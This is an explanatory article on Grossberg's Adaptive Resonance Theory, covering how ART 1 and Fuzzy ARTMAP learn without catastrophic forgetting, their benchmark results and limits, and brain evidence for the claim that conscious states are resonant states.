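# Adaptive Resonance Theory: Grossberg's neural networks and the claim that conscious states are resonant states

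## The stability–plasticity dilemma and how ART 1 learns

Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART) is a theory of how the brain learns to recognise objects and events, and also a family of artificial neural networks that work on the same principles. Stephen Grossberg of Boston University introduced the theory in 1976, and in the 1980s he and his colleague Gail Carpenter began to turn it into algorithms for engineers. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections, and it learns by changing the strengths of those connections, called weights. Most networks adjust their weights a little with every training input. An ART network first compares the input with a stored expectation and learns only if the two agree well enough. Grossberg calls this agreement resonance, and he holds that every conscious state is a resonant state of the brain.

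### How new learning can erase old

In *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Grossberg (2000) calls the problem of learning new things quickly without losing old ones the stability–plasticity dilemma. His everyday example is that a person can learn to recognise a new friend without forgetting their parents' faces. Many learning algorithms lose old learning when they are trained on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Making every weight change very small protects what a network has already learned, but only by preventing it from learning new material.

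Competitive learning, which Grossberg and Christoph von der Malsburg introduced in the early 1970s, shows how the loss happens. A competitive network has several categories, each with its own weights. The category whose weights most resemble an input wins, and its weights move towards that input even if the match is poor.

Suppose each input is a single number and the network has two categories, with weights at 0 and 10. If a long run of 4s arrives, the first category is nearer, so it wins every time and its weight moves from 0 to 4, erasing what the category stood for before. If the 0s return, the weight moves back, and if runs of 0s and 4s keep alternating, it never settles. An engineer can make it settle by shrinking the weight changes as training goes on, but then the network stops learning anything new, which is the other half of the dilemma.

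In 1976 Grossberg published two papers that share the title *Adaptive pattern classification and universal recoding*. According to Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, the first described the instability of competitive learning, and the second proposed that learned expectations, sent from the category level back down to the feature level, could stabilise it. He named the dilemma in a 1980 paper, *How does a brain build a cognitive code?* When David Rumelhart and David Zipser published competitive-learning models in 1985, Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, replied that his 1976 work had already shown that all of them were unstable over time.

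In 1987, Carpenter and Grossberg published ART 1, the first ART network meant for engineering use. It accepts only binary inputs, strings of 0s and 1s in which each digit marks a feature as absent or present. Later ART networks handle real-valued and labelled data, but ART 1 still shows the mechanism most clearly because every step can be worked out on paper.

### One cycle of ART 1

ART 1 has one layer of units that stand for features and a second layer of units that stand for categories. Weighted connections run in both directions between the layers. The weights from a category unit down to the feature units form the category's template, the network's record of what a member of that category should look like. A separate circuit, which Carpenter and Grossberg call the orienting subsystem, can shut a category off.

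Carpenter and Grossberg (1993) describe the cycle in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*. An input activates the units for its features, which send signals through weighted connections to the second layer. Each category there sums the signals it receives, and competition leaves only the category with the largest total active. A plain competitive network works the same way up to this point, but would now update the winner. In ART 1, the winner instead sends its template down to the first layer, where it is compared with the input. Only the features that the input and the template share stay active.

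In *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Carpenter and Grossberg (1986) describe an orienting subsystem that is excited by the input and inhibited by activity in the first layer. As long as the first layer carries the whole input, this inhibition keeps the orienting subsystem quiet. A poor match silences many features in the first layer, which weakens the inhibition, and the orienting subsystem fires a burst that shuts off the active category for as long as the input lasts, a process called reset. Once that category's template is gone, the full input reappears in the first layer and the remaining categories compete again. The search continues until a category matches well enough or until it reaches an uncommitted unit, one that has not yet learned anything. An uncommitted unit accepts any input and starts a new category.

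If the match is good, the shared features and the category excite each other, which keeps both active. In the brain theory, this mutual excitation is resonance, and it lasts long enough for the weights to change. Activity changes much faster than weights do, so the network drops a badly matching category before the mismatch can change its weights. The category also learns only the features that survived the comparison. Programmers who implement ART 1 usually leave out the mutual excitation, and in the algorithm resonance just means that the chosen category has passed the matching test.

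Vigilance, a threshold from 0 to 1, sets how strict the test is. It is the share of the input that must remain after the comparison.

### The ART Matching Rule

For the comparison to work, the first layer has to respond differently to signals from below and signals from above. An input must be able to activate features on its own, or the network could never register anything new, but a template alone must not activate them, because the network would then respond to its own expectations as if they were input.

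Carpenter and Grossberg's solution was the 2/3 Rule, which Grossberg later called the ART Matching Rule. A feature unit can receive three signals: the input, the template, and a gain-control signal sent equally to every unit in the layer. It fires fully only if it receives at least two of them at once. When an input arrives and no category is active, the gain control is on, so the unit for each feature in the input receives two signals and fires. When a category sends down its template, it also turns the gain control off. A unit then needs both the input and the template, so units for features that appear only in the input stop firing.

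A template that arrives before any input supplies only one of the three signals, so its features become readier to fire but do not fire. Psychologists call this priming. Grossberg's example is a person who stands to win $10,000 for finding a yellow ball within half a second. Expecting the ball helps the person detect it faster and strengthens the response to it, but does not make the person see a ball when none is there. In 1986, Carpenter and Grossberg allowed an exception in which a template may activate its features without any input if some other process, which they described as an "act of will", switches the gain control on.

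### The formulas and a worked example

Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, give the whole of ART 1 in a few lines. Write x for the input and w for a category's template, both strings of d bits. Let x∧w be the string that has a 1 only where both have a 1, and let |·| count the 1s in a string. Their equations for the upward signal and the upward weights combine into a single choice score:

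choice = L · |x∧w| / (L − 1 + |w|), with L > 1

The category with the highest score goes to the matching test, where ρ is the vigilance:

match = |x∧w| / |x|, which must be at least ρ

If it passes, it learns:

w ← x∧w

The two fractions have the same numerator but different denominators. The choice score depends mainly on how much of the template appears in the input, while the match depends on how much of the input appears in the template. A small template can therefore have a high choice score and still fail the match test, which is there to catch cases where the input contains much that the template leaves out.

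The L − 1 in the denominator ensures that when two templates both lie wholly inside the input, the larger one wins. Without it, all such templates would get the same score. A larger L also favours uncommitted units, whose templates start as all 1s and therefore match any input perfectly.

This example uses ten features, L = 2 and a vigilance of 0.7. The network receives three different inputs, then the first and third again. The table shows the choice scores before each decision.

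| Input | Category 1 | Category 2 | Uncommitted unit | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111000000 | – | – | 0.73 | 4/4 | Founds category 1 |
| 1110000000 | 1.20 | – | 0.55 | 3/3 | Joins category 1, whose template becomes 1110000000 |
| 1110000011 | 1.50 | – | 0.91 | 3/5, then 5/5 | Reset of category 1; founds category 2 |
| 1111000000 again | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 3/4 | Category 1, no change |
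| 1110000011 again | 1.50 | 1.67 | 0.91 | 5/5 | Category 2, no change |

The first template contains all three of the second input's features, so the input passes with a match of 3/3, and learning reduces the template from four bits to three. The third input contains that whole template, which gives category 1 the highest choice score. But the template matches only three of the input's five features, and this ratio of 0.6 is below the 0.7 threshold. The network resets category 1 without changing it, then moves on to the uncommitted unit and creates category 2. A competitive network with the same choice rule would have updated category 1 instead.

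When the first input is presented again, the template no longer contains the fourth bit that this input contributed. The input still matches at 3/4, so it resonates with category 1, and the template does not change because all its remaining bits are in the input. When the third input is presented again, it activates category 2 directly, without a search. Carpenter and Grossberg call this direct access and count it among the network's main virtues, because once learning has settled, the time needed to recognise a familiar input does not grow with the number of categories.

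Changing vigilance alone can change the number of categories. At 0.5, the third input's match of 3/5 would have been enough for it to join category 1, and all three inputs would share one category defined by their first three features. At 0.8, the returning first input would fail against both categories, with a match of 3/4 each time, and create a third, so every input would end up with its own category. Carpenter and Grossberg described the same range in 1993, from broad categories with abstract templates at low vigilance to what amounts to storing individual examples at very high vigilance. L can also affect the number of categories. With L = 10, the third input would give the uncommitted unit a score of 2.63 against 2.50 for category 1, and would create a new category even at a vigilance of 0.5.

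Because the match is a proportion, the same mismatch matters more between patterns with few features than between patterns with many. In their 1986 paper, Carpenter and Grossberg compare a pair of three-feature patterns with a pair of 31-feature patterns. The patterns in each pair differ in one feature. At a vigilance of 0.7, the first pair matches at 2/3, so the network separates them. The second pair matches at 30/31, so the network groups them together and deletes the differing feature from the template as noise.

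### Why the templates settle

The core of the stability proof is that learning replaces w with x∧w, which can turn a 1 into a 0 but never the reverse. Every change to a template therefore permanently removes at least one 1, so a template of d bits can change at most d times, regardless of the number or order of inputs. Unlike the weight that wandered between 0 and 4, a template can never return to a value it has left.

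That is half of what Brito da Silva and colleagues mean by stability. They also require that an endless stream of inputs produce only finitely many categories. This too follows from the formulas, because two categories can never end up with the same template. Suppose an input were about to trim one category's template down to one that another category already had. Both templates would overlap with the input in the same bits, so both categories would have the same match. But the category with the smaller template would have the higher choice score, so the network would reach it first and stop there. An input can't create a duplicate category either, because a template identical to the input gets the top score and a perfect match (ties go to the older category). Ten features therefore allow at most 1,023 categories, one for each string with at least one 1, and each can change at most ten times.

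The 1987 result covers the full network, with its continuous activity and gradually changing weights, so it needs more than this counting argument. Carpenter and Grossberg stated the conditions in a summary a year earlier. The inputs must be binary, but they can be arbitrarily many and complex, can come in any order, and need not be statistically independent or otherwise well behaved. The network must obey the 2/3 Rule and three laws for its weights, called the Weber Law Rule, the Associative Decay Rule and the Template Learning Rule. In the algorithm, the Weber Law Rule appears as the division by template size in the choice score, and the Associative Decay Rule as the removal of bits that the input lacks. The 2/3 Rule is indispensable because if features absent from the template stayed active during the comparison, learning would add them to the template. Removed bits would then return,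 and the bound of at most d changes would fail. In practice, a network with a fixed number of units can create new categories only until it has used them all.

The counting argument doesn't depend on vigilance, so a network with vigilance set to 0 would have equally stable templates, but many of them could be nearly empty. In a network of 100 features with L = 2, suppose a four-bit input shares only one bit with a three-bit template. That category scores 0.5, against 0.08 for an uncommitted unit. With no matching test to reject the category, learning would permanently trim its template to the one shared bit. The trimming rule therefore makes the categories stable, but vigilance is needed to keep them useful.

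Even with a sensible vigilance, a stable template can be a bad one. If the second input in the worked example was a damaged copy of the first, category 1 has lost its fourth feature to the damage, and no later input can restore it. The order of inputs also matters. If 1110000011 comes first, it founds category 1. The input 1111000000 then joins at 3/4 and trims the template to three bits. When 1110000011 returns, it matches at only 3/5, so the network rejects it from the category it founded. The theorem guarantees that such reshuffling ends, but not that the final grouping is the one the user wanted, and ART 1 has no automatic way to find the vigilance that would produce that grouping. Brito da Silva and colleagues say that choosing the vigilance is difficult in clustering problems, and that it replaces choosing the number of clusters.

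Grossberg gives the letters E and F as a case where similarity alone misleads. If the inputs were raw pixels, which he says they generally would not be, the two letters might settle into one category, since the distinction between them is a cultural convention. Under ART 1's formulas, if the pixels of F all lie within those of E, F matches a template of E perfectly, and no vigilance setting, not even 1, can reject it on first presentation. The network can separate the letters only when E is presented again after F has trimmed the template, and only if vigilance is high enough. It needs external feedback to register that it has confused them. Carpenter and Grossberg had already proposed in 1986 that negative feedback after an error should raise vigilance and force finer distinctions, an idea they later built into their networks for labelled data.

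## Later ART networks: algorithms, tests on data and applications

ART 1 accepts only strings of 0s and 1s, while most measurements are quantities such as brightness or temperature. Carpenter and Grossberg first addressed this with ART 2 (1987), which groups real-valued inputs, and followed it in 1991 with a faster version, ART 2-A. According to Brito da Silva and colleagues, ART 2-A normalises every input and measures a match by how nearly input and template point in the same direction. This discards the input's magnitude, so the network cannot distinguish (0.2, 0.3) from (0.4, 0.6), which lie in the same direction. Fuzzy ART, also from 1991, preserves the size of each feature and reuses ART 1's formulas almost unchanged. It has largely replaced both earlier networks.

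### Fuzzy ART

*Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) replaced one rule in ART 1. ART 1 keeps a feature only if the input and the template both have it, whereas Fuzzy ART keeps the smaller of their two values for that feature. The two rules give the same result when the values are 0s and 1s. The name comes from fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong to a set to some degree and the minimum is used for "and".

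Before the comparison, a step called complement coding doubles the input. For every feature value a, which must lie between 0 and 1, the network also receives 1 − a. A point with d features becomes a list I of 2d numbers that always add up to d. Write I∧w for the list of smaller values and |·| for the sum of a list. The rules are then:

choice = |I∧w| / (α + |w|), with α a small positive number

match = |I∧w| / d, which must be at least the vigilance ρ

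w ← β(I∧w) + (1 − β)w, with β between 0 and 1

Setting β to 1 gives fast learning, in which one presentation completes the weight change. The network searches for a category as ART 1 does.

With complement coding and fast learning, each category's weights also describe the smallest box that encloses its members. The first d weights record the lowest value of each feature among the members, and the other d weights record 1 minus the highest value. A new category is a single point, and learning stretches the box only as far as needed to enclose each new member. If the size of a box is the sum of its side lengths, one for each feature, then the match equals 1 − (size of the stretched box)/d. Requiring a match of at least ρ is therefore the same as forbidding any box larger than d(1 − ρ).

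With two features and a vigilance of 0.75, no box may exceed a size of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The first point, (0.2, 0.3), starts category 1 with the template (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7). The second point, (0.4, 0.5), has the code (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5). Taking the smaller value at each position of the code and the template gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5), which adds up to 1.6, so the match is 1.6/2 = 0.8. This is above the vigilance, so the point joins category 1, whose box now runs from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5) and has a size of 0.4. The third point, (0.9, 0.8), would stretch the box to a size of 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Its match is 0.4, below the vigilance, so it starts category 2.

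Complement coding also lets the network distinguish F from E, whereas ART 1 accepted F as an E at any vigilance. The input now records which pixels are blank, so F's missing bottom stroke lowers the match score, and a high enough vigilance separates the letters the first time F is presented.

Complement coding was originally introduced to solve a problem that Moore described in a 1989 study of clustering algorithms. According to Carpenter and colleagues, Moore showed that templates can cycle endlessly if they can both grow and shrink to match their inputs. Templates that can only shrink are stable, but they drift towards zero and then fail the matching test for most inputs, so the network keeps creating new categories. Carpenter and colleagues simulated this with random points in a square at a vigilance of 0.4. Categories piled up near the origin without complement coding, whereas with it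 eight category boxes covered the whole square and learning stopped.

Each weight must converge, because it can only fall and cannot go below zero. The counting argument for ART 1 does not apply here, since a real-valued weight can shrink any number of times by ever smaller amounts. Carpenter and colleagues also proved that with fast learning and α close to zero, learning is complete after one presentation of each item in a finite set. Some items may still select a different category when presented again.

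### Learning labels with Fuzzy ARTMAP

Fuzzy ART groups inputs by similarity alone. Fuzzy ARTMAP, which Carpenter, Grossberg and three colleagues published in 1992, learns to predict a label for each input. It has one Fuzzy ART module for the inputs and another for the labels. A table of links between the modules, called the map field, ties each input category to a single label. When the labels are simple class names, programmers usually drop the second module and attach the names directly to the input categories.

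*A Neural Network Architecture for Autonomous Learning, Recognition, and Prediction* (Carpenter and Grossberg, 1993) describes how the network handles a wrong prediction. A process called match tracking raises vigilance to just above the match that the winning category achieved, so that category now fails the test and the network searches for another. In the worked example, suppose that (0.4, 0.5) has a different label from (0.2, 0.3). Category 1 passes with a match of 0.8 but predicts the wrong label, so vigilance rises from 0.75 to slightly more than 0.8. No other category exists, so the network creates a new one for the point. Vigilance returns to 0.75 for the next input.

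The network therefore starts with broad categories and makes finer ones only where a broad one leads to an error. This lets it learn a rare exception from one example, such as an unusual medical case among similar routine ones. A user can also read each box as a rule that predicts a label when the features fall within certain ranges.

### Tests on data

ARTMAP far outperformed other methods on early benchmarks. Carpenter and Grossberg reported that it classified 96% of a letter-recognition database correctly, against 82% for a genetic algorithm, a method that evolves its rules by selection and recombination. On a medical database, ARTMAP scored 91%, against 60% for a statistical method. On another benchmark, Fuzzy ARTMAP needed five passes through the training data, compared with 20,000 for backpropagation. Backpropagation, the standard training method for networks with several layers, traces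 output errors back through the layers and adjusts the weights slightly each time.

One such comparison used a task called circle-in-the-square, in which a network must classify points in a square as inside or outside a circle that covers half the area. After one pass through 100 training points, Fuzzy ARTMAP classified 88.6% of test points correctly and had 12 categories. After one pass through 100,000 points, it reached 98.0% with 121 categories. The backpropagation networks, which another researcher had trained, needed about 5,000 passes and scored about 90%. But that researcher had stopped training once they reached 90% on the training points, so the result is good evidence that Fuzzy ARTMAP learns quickly, but not that it is more accurate.

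Recent work has focused on extending the networks and making them easier to use. *Deep ARTMAP* (Melton, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2025) stacks several ART modules so that each category at one level divides into finer categories at the next. Its example links the word "bird" to many photographs and each photograph to many recordings of birdsong. The paper gives the algorithm but reports no test results. Free implementations of it are available in the Python package artlib and the Julia package AdaptiveResonance.jl.

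Qu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Initialization-Agnostic Clustering with Iterative Adaptive Resonance Theory*, addressed the problem of choosing the vigilance. Their method runs Fuzzy ART over the whole dataset repeatedly. After each pass, it deletes every category that has lost members since the previous pass and lowers the vigilance of the remaining categories by 1%. They compared it with Fuzzy ART and four other ART variants on 15 small datasets of 150 to 788 items. To simulate a user who doesn't know which vigilance to choose, they tried every value from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01, with ten random input orders for each.

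Qu and colleagues scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters reproduce the true groups and about 0 when they agree only by chance. On the Iris dataset, which holds measurements of three species of flower, ordinary Fuzzy ART scored 0.61 at its best vigilance and averaged 0.37 over all the vigilance values tested. The iterative version had a best score of 0.70 and an average of 0.46. It had the highest average of the six methods on 14 of the 15 datasets. The exception was Spiral, whose groups curl around one another, where it did worse than ordinary Fuzzy ART. Qu and colleagues also report that the procedure can fall into loops.

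The iterative version scores better than Fuzzy ART, but it has two drawbacks that the scores don't measure. It must store the data and go through it again, and it deletes categories. Fuzzy ART can learn from a stream of data, discarding each item, without ever deleting a category. These drawbacks hardly matter for a fixed dataset, but a user with a fixed dataset has less need of ART's protection against forgetting.

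Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, kept to the stricter conditions. Their networks saw each training image once and stored none. With vigilance at 0.9, the undefended networks gave these results:

| Dataset | Training images | Correct on test images | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 7,291 | 92.3% | about 6,000 |
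| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 94.9% | about 56,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 80.7% | about 57,000 |
| EMNIST-Letters (handwritten letters) | 124,800 | 80.8% | about 114,000 |

The most important result, in the last column, is that the network created 93 categories for every 100 MNIST images. It discarded the images but kept templates for nearly all of them, so it recognised a new digit mainly by finding the most similar earlier one. Carpenter and Grossberg had expected this to happen at very high vigilance.

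The study mainly examined deliberate attacks, in which someone who knows the network's weights alters each pixel slightly to cause an error. When Cairns and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.30 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, accuracy on images that the network had previously classified correctly fell to 0.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 31.7% on MNIST. Training on attacked images in two stages, mild attacks first, raised these figures to 23.0% and 45.8%, but the number of categories grew to 121,000 and 89,000. In an ordinary network, attacked images tend to match their category less well than clean ones do, so a low match can serve as a warning. After training on selected attacks, this order could reverse, and the warning would then flag clean images more often than attacked ones.

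### Industrial use and demonstrations

In 1993, Carpenter and Grossberg listed more than a dozen applications of ART networks, including mobile robots, nuclear plant monitoring, electrocardiogram analysis and sonar. The list does not separate systems in daily use from experiments.

Boeing's retrieval of aircraft parts is the best-known industrial case. An engineer who needs a bracket would rather reuse an existing design than draw a new one, which means searching for parts by similarity. *An industrial application of neural networks to reusable design*, a 1991 Boeing technical report by Thomas Caudell and four colleagues, describes the system. The task suits ART because the inventory keeps growing and nobody wants to retrain the system with every new part. Carpenter and Grossberg say the inventory holds 16 million parts and that other algorithms fail in this case. Their entry reports no retrieval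 accuracy and no comparison with other methods, so it supports the claim that industry adopted ART but does not show how much better ART worked than an alternative.

Work on remote sensing, the classification of land from aerial or satellite measurements, is easier to check but further from practical use. In *Fuzzy ARTMAP systems with graded signal function and with point-box coding*, Carpenter and Kopčo tested two modified networks on a dataset of this kind. Both were more accurate than the baseline, standard Fuzzy ARTMAP, which is also an ART network, and their categories were of similar complexity.

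### Order, noise and the number of categories

ART 1's successors also depend on input order. For example, suppose the first two points of the worked example are joined by a third at (0.55, 0.6). If the points arrive from lowest to highest, the original two share a box and the new one gets its own. If they arrive from highest to lowest, the middle point shares a box with the new one, and the lowest gets its own. A box around all three would have a size of 0.65, above the limit of 0.5.

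Carpenter and Grossberg measured the effect of training order by training Fuzzy ARTMAP on the same 1,000 circle-in-the-square points in five random orders. The worst run scored 85.9% and the average was 90.5%. Letting the five trained networks vote raised the score to 93.9%, and adding more networks brought little further gain. Voting works well when the data are stored and can be reshuffled, but a robot that meets each event once receives its data in only one order.

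Noise does more lasting damage. Suppose a category labelled "inside" has the box from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5), and a point at (0.3, 0.4) arrives with the wrong label, "outside". Match tracking gives the point its own category. If the same point later arrives with the correct label, the choice rule selects the smaller box, so the network again predicts "outside". Because the match is perfect, match tracking would have to raise vigilance above 1 to reject this category. No category can pass at that level, so the network learns nothing from the correction. Carpenter (1996), in *Distributed Activation, Search, and Learning by ART and ARTMAP Neural Networks*, acknowledged that fast learning from noisy data can make categories multiply when only one category can win.

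Several remedies exist, but each has a drawback. Carpenter and colleagues proposed fast learning for a category's first member and slower learning afterwards, so that a single faulty input cannot rewrite a template, but learning may then need repeated inputs to settle. Slower learning would not have helped with the mislabelled point, which was the first member of its category. In 1996 Carpenter proposed distributed coding, in which several categories respond to an input and share the learning. Another variant, Gaussian ART, describes each category by the average and spread of its members, which reduces the growth of categories in noisy data. Moore's dilemma still applies, because averages can move in both directions and the proof that relies on weights only ever shrinking no longer holds.

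Fast learning has statistical weaknesses. Each box stores the lowest and highest values of its members, which a single outlier can distort more than any other figures. A box can only grow until it reaches its limit, so it does not become more reliable with more data as an average does. More data also do not undo the influence of the first few points, which determine where the boxes start. Where two classes overlap, the right answer is a probability, but basic Fuzzy ARTMAP gives a single label. Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1995) responded with a version that estimates probabilities, moving some way towards the slow learning that ART was meant to avoid. In one of its modes, the network first learns a fixed number of categories and then adjusts their weights gradually, which also stops the number of categories from growing.

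### Why deep networks kept the lead

In 1991 Carpenter and colleagues argued that backpropagation could not learn quickly without forgetting. It changes weights until the error disappears, so removing the whole error on each new example would overwrite what the network had learned from the others. The argument was sound, and forgetting is still a research problem for deep networks, which have many layers and learn by backpropagation. Engineers mostly avoided forgetting by training slowly on stored and shuffled data.

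In return they got networks that learn their own features. Fuzzy ARTMAP compares inputs feature by feature, using whatever features the user supplies. If those features are pixels, moving a handwritten digit sideways changes many of them at once, and the match can fail even though the digit is the same. A deep network can learn internal features that change little when the digit moves. ART's guarantee covers the categories a network builds on its features but doesn't improve the features themselves, which is why ten digits took 56,000 categories.

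Deep networks have meanwhile become better at retaining what they learn. In a common test, a network learns the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, in stages and must then distinguish between all the classes presented so far. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) revises an older method that limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier classes. In three versions of the test, the old method averaged 33%, 27% and 20% correct. The revised method averaged 64%, 61% and 53% without storing any old images. These figures are not comparable with those of Cairns and colleagues, who used simpler images and compared Fuzzy ARTMAP only with other versions of itself.

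A simpler solution is to learn good features once from a large collection of images, then freeze them. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) does this and trains only a small adapter and a classifier as new classes arrive. In comparisons reported in *CIFNet* (2025), methods with frozen features performed about as well as methods that keep adjusting the whole network. The frozen-feature methods had the best average accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, but not on CIFAR-100.

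An ART network could classify such features. Melton and colleagues allow for this in Deep ARTMAP, where each module accepts any transformation of the data that the user provides. The features would then come from backpropagation, and ART would protect only the categories. If an engineer later retrained the deep network, the same photograph would produce different feature values, and the templates ART had preserved would no longer fit them. ART has a clearer advantage where a system must learn from each example immediately, without storing it. Cairns and colleagues point out that much research on continual learning does not meet this condition, because it relies on replaying old examples or on repeated training.

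## Brain and behavioural evidence for the claim that conscious states are resonant

Grossberg holds that no brain state can be conscious without mutual excitation, although engineers can leave it out of an ART program. The idea grew out of his work on learning. In *The Link between Brain Learning, Attention, and Consciousness*, Grossberg (1999) proposed that the processes that keep learning stable, such as matching and attention, also lead to conscious experience.

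### Which resonances are conscious

In *The resonant brain*, Grossberg (2019) claims that "all conscious states are resonant states" but that not all resonant states are conscious. A conscious state without resonance would therefore refute the claim, but an unconscious resonance would not.

Grossberg gives two examples of resonances that stay unconscious. In one, the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex excite each other and stabilise what an animal has learned about its location. In the other, parietal and prefrontal areas excite each other and help to open "gates" in the basal ganglia, which release a chosen thought or action. He says neither can become conscious because neither includes feature detectors, by which he means cells that respond to an external sense such as vision or to the internal senses behind emotion.

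Some brain processes cannot resonate. To guide a reach, the brain subtracts the arm's current position from the target position, and the difference shrinks to zero as the arm arrives. A perfect match therefore leaves no activity to amplify. Grossberg thinks this is why people are not conscious of the position signals that steer their arms, even though they can consciously decide to reach.

The International Neural Network Society's *Explaining Conscious Experience with Brain Resonance*, a summary of one of his talks, lists six resonances that he thinks do support conscious experience:

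- surface–shroud: seeing visual qualities such as colour and brightness
- feature–category: recognising objects and scenes
- stream–shroud: hearing sounds
- spectral–pitch-and-timbre: recognising the sources of sounds
- item–list: recognising speech and language
- cognitive–emotional: having feelings and recognising them

A feature–category resonance is the ART cycle in the visual system, where Grossberg places the categories in the inferotemporal cortex. When this resonance forms, the person knows what object they are seeing.

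A surface–shroud resonance joins V4, a visual area that represents surfaces, to the posterior parietal cortex, which directs spatial attention. The "shroud" is a pattern of attention that fits the shape of a surface. When a person looks at a bright bar and a dim one, each position on the bars excites a matching position in the parietal cortex, where the positions compete and send excitation back. The bright bar receives more attention, and the returning excitation makes it look even brighter. Grossberg says that when people see a familiar object and know what it is, both resonances are active and synchronise through the visual areas they share.

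### What consciousness is for

Grossberg's account of the purpose of consciousness starts with the retina's poor image. Each eye has a blind spot, and blood vessels cast shadows across the rest of the retina. A straight line therefore reaches the brain with pieces missing, and the raw image can't guide a person's reach towards those pieces. Several stages of visual processing complete the line's edges and fill in its colour. Grossberg proposes that resonance with the parietal cortex marks the stage at which the surface is complete enough to act on, and that people consciously see the result of this stage.

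Grossberg uses the same idea to explain why people don't see everything they recognise. When a vertical bar crosses in front of a horizontal one, viewers recognise that the horizontal bar continues behind it but don't see the hidden part. In his model, the visual area V2 completes the hidden part for recognition, while V4 represents only the exposed surfaces. If people saw the completed part, every object in front of another would look transparent, and they might try to reach through it. Grossberg asks for more experiments that separate recognising from seeing in such cases.

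### Cortical feedback and brain rhythms

The thalamus relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, and the cortex sends many connections back. In *Feature-linked synchronization of thalamic relay cell firing*, Sillito and colleagues (1994) recorded from pairs of relay cells in anaesthetised cats while contours moved across the cells' fields of view. Cells whose fields lay along the same contour fired in synchrony, and the synchrony depended on the visual cortex. They concluded that feedback from the cortex strengthens the input for features that the cortex has already detected.

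That is close to the matching process in ART, and later studies also found that the feedback matters. *Robust effects of corticothalamic feedback and behavioral state on movie responses* (2022) reports that suppressing the primary visual cortex in mice watching films made the thalamus respond less strongly. *Corticothalamic gating of population auditory thalamocortical transmission in mouse* (2021) links feedback from the auditory cortex to synchrony in the thalamus.

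None of this is evidence about consciousness, because the cats were anaesthetised and the 2021 study found similar all-or-none cortical responses in slices of brain tissue. The cat result even raises a difficulty for Grossberg. Feedback amplified and synchronised the activity of relay cells, which look like feature detectors because they respond directly to input from the eye, yet the animals were presumably unconscious. He could answer that this loop is not one of his six resonances, but he would then need to explain what it lacks.

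The theory also makes a more specific prediction about brain rhythms. In *Spikes, synchrony, attention, and learning*, Grossberg and Versace (2008) simulated the thalamus and the layers of the cortex with spiking neurons. A good match between input and expectation produced fast gamma oscillations, and a large mismatch produced slower beta oscillations. In *A Unified Neural Theory of Conscious Seeing, Hearing, Feeling, and Knowing*, Grossberg (2020) says that experiments on V1, V4 and the hippocampus have since supported this prediction.

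A later experiment that was not designed to test ART found much the same pattern. Uran and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding of natural images by V1 firing rates and rhythmic synchronization*, recorded from V1 in awake monkeys viewing natural images. They used a neural network to estimate how well the surroundings of each image patch predicted the patch. Gamma synchrony increased with the predictability of simple features, and images with low predictability produced strong, late beta synchrony. The result supports the proposed link between matching and rhythm. But the "expectation" came from the rest of the image rather than from a learned category, and the experiment did not compare images the monkeys saw with images they failed to see.

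### Does a match strengthen activity or suppress it?

In predictive coding, a rival account of feedback, a match has the opposite effect. Higher areas predict the activity of lower ones, and the prediction cancels the part of the signal it matches, so only the error travels upwards. If a person expects a yellow ball and one appears, the error cells should respond weakly, whereas in ART the cells for the ball's features should respond more strongly.

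Bastos and colleagues (2020), in *Layer and rhythm specificity for predictive routing*, reported results that favour predictive coding. They recorded from five areas of the monkey cortex during blocks of trials in which the next picture was either predictable or unpredictable. Unpredictable pictures produced more spiking and more gamma activity, while predictable ones produced more activity in the slower beta and alpha bands. Grossberg and Versace had predicted the reverse. The conflict is not quite direct, because a mismatch in ART requires a definite expectation, and a monkey that has no idea which picture is coming does not have one.

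Measuring total activity does not show whether a state is resonant, because in ART an expectation strengthens the features it matches and suppresses the ones it leaves out. Suppose five feature cells each fire ten times a second, and the expectation includes three of the five features. If the three matched cells speed up to 14 and the other two stop, the total falls from 50 to 42. In *Less Is More*, Kok, Jehee and de Lange (2012) found something similar with brain scans. A tone told volunteers which way a striped pattern would probably tilt. Expected patterns produced a weaker response in V1, yet the researchers could read the tilt from that response more accurately.

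Predictive-coding models are also consistent with this result, since most of them contain a second set of cells that represent the object and need not stop firing after a match. A decisive test would have to record the two kinds of cell separately while an animal's specific, learned expectation is met or violated. Even that test would show only how feedback works, because either answer could also be true of unconscious perception.

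### A simulated illusion

Grossberg's group has simulated many visual effects, such as neon colour spreading. In this illusion, black arcs continue as blue arcs on a white page. Viewers see a faint blue square, although the paper between the arcs is white.

In the model, the brain computes edges and surface colours separately. Black against white gives a stronger edge signal than blue against white, so where the arcs meet, the black edge inhibits the blue one and opens a small gap in it. Blue leaks out through the gap. Other cells form the outline of a square by connecting the points where the colours change, and the blue spreads until it reaches that outline.

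Varin described the illusion in 1971 and van Tuijl in 1975, before Grossberg published his account of edges and surfaces in 1984, so the simulation explains an effect he already knew about. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (2024) gives more weight to predictions about facts that were unknown at the time and played no part in motivating the theory. Grossberg's models have produced some predictions of this kind. In 1994 he predicted that the brain first assigns an edge with no clear depth to every possible depth along the line of sight. Ten years later, Yazdanbakhsh and Watanabe reported that horizontal and vertical illusory lines differ in how they affect the apparent depth of a surface, which Grossberg counts as support. Yazdanbakhsh has also written modelling papers with him, so the test was not fully independent.

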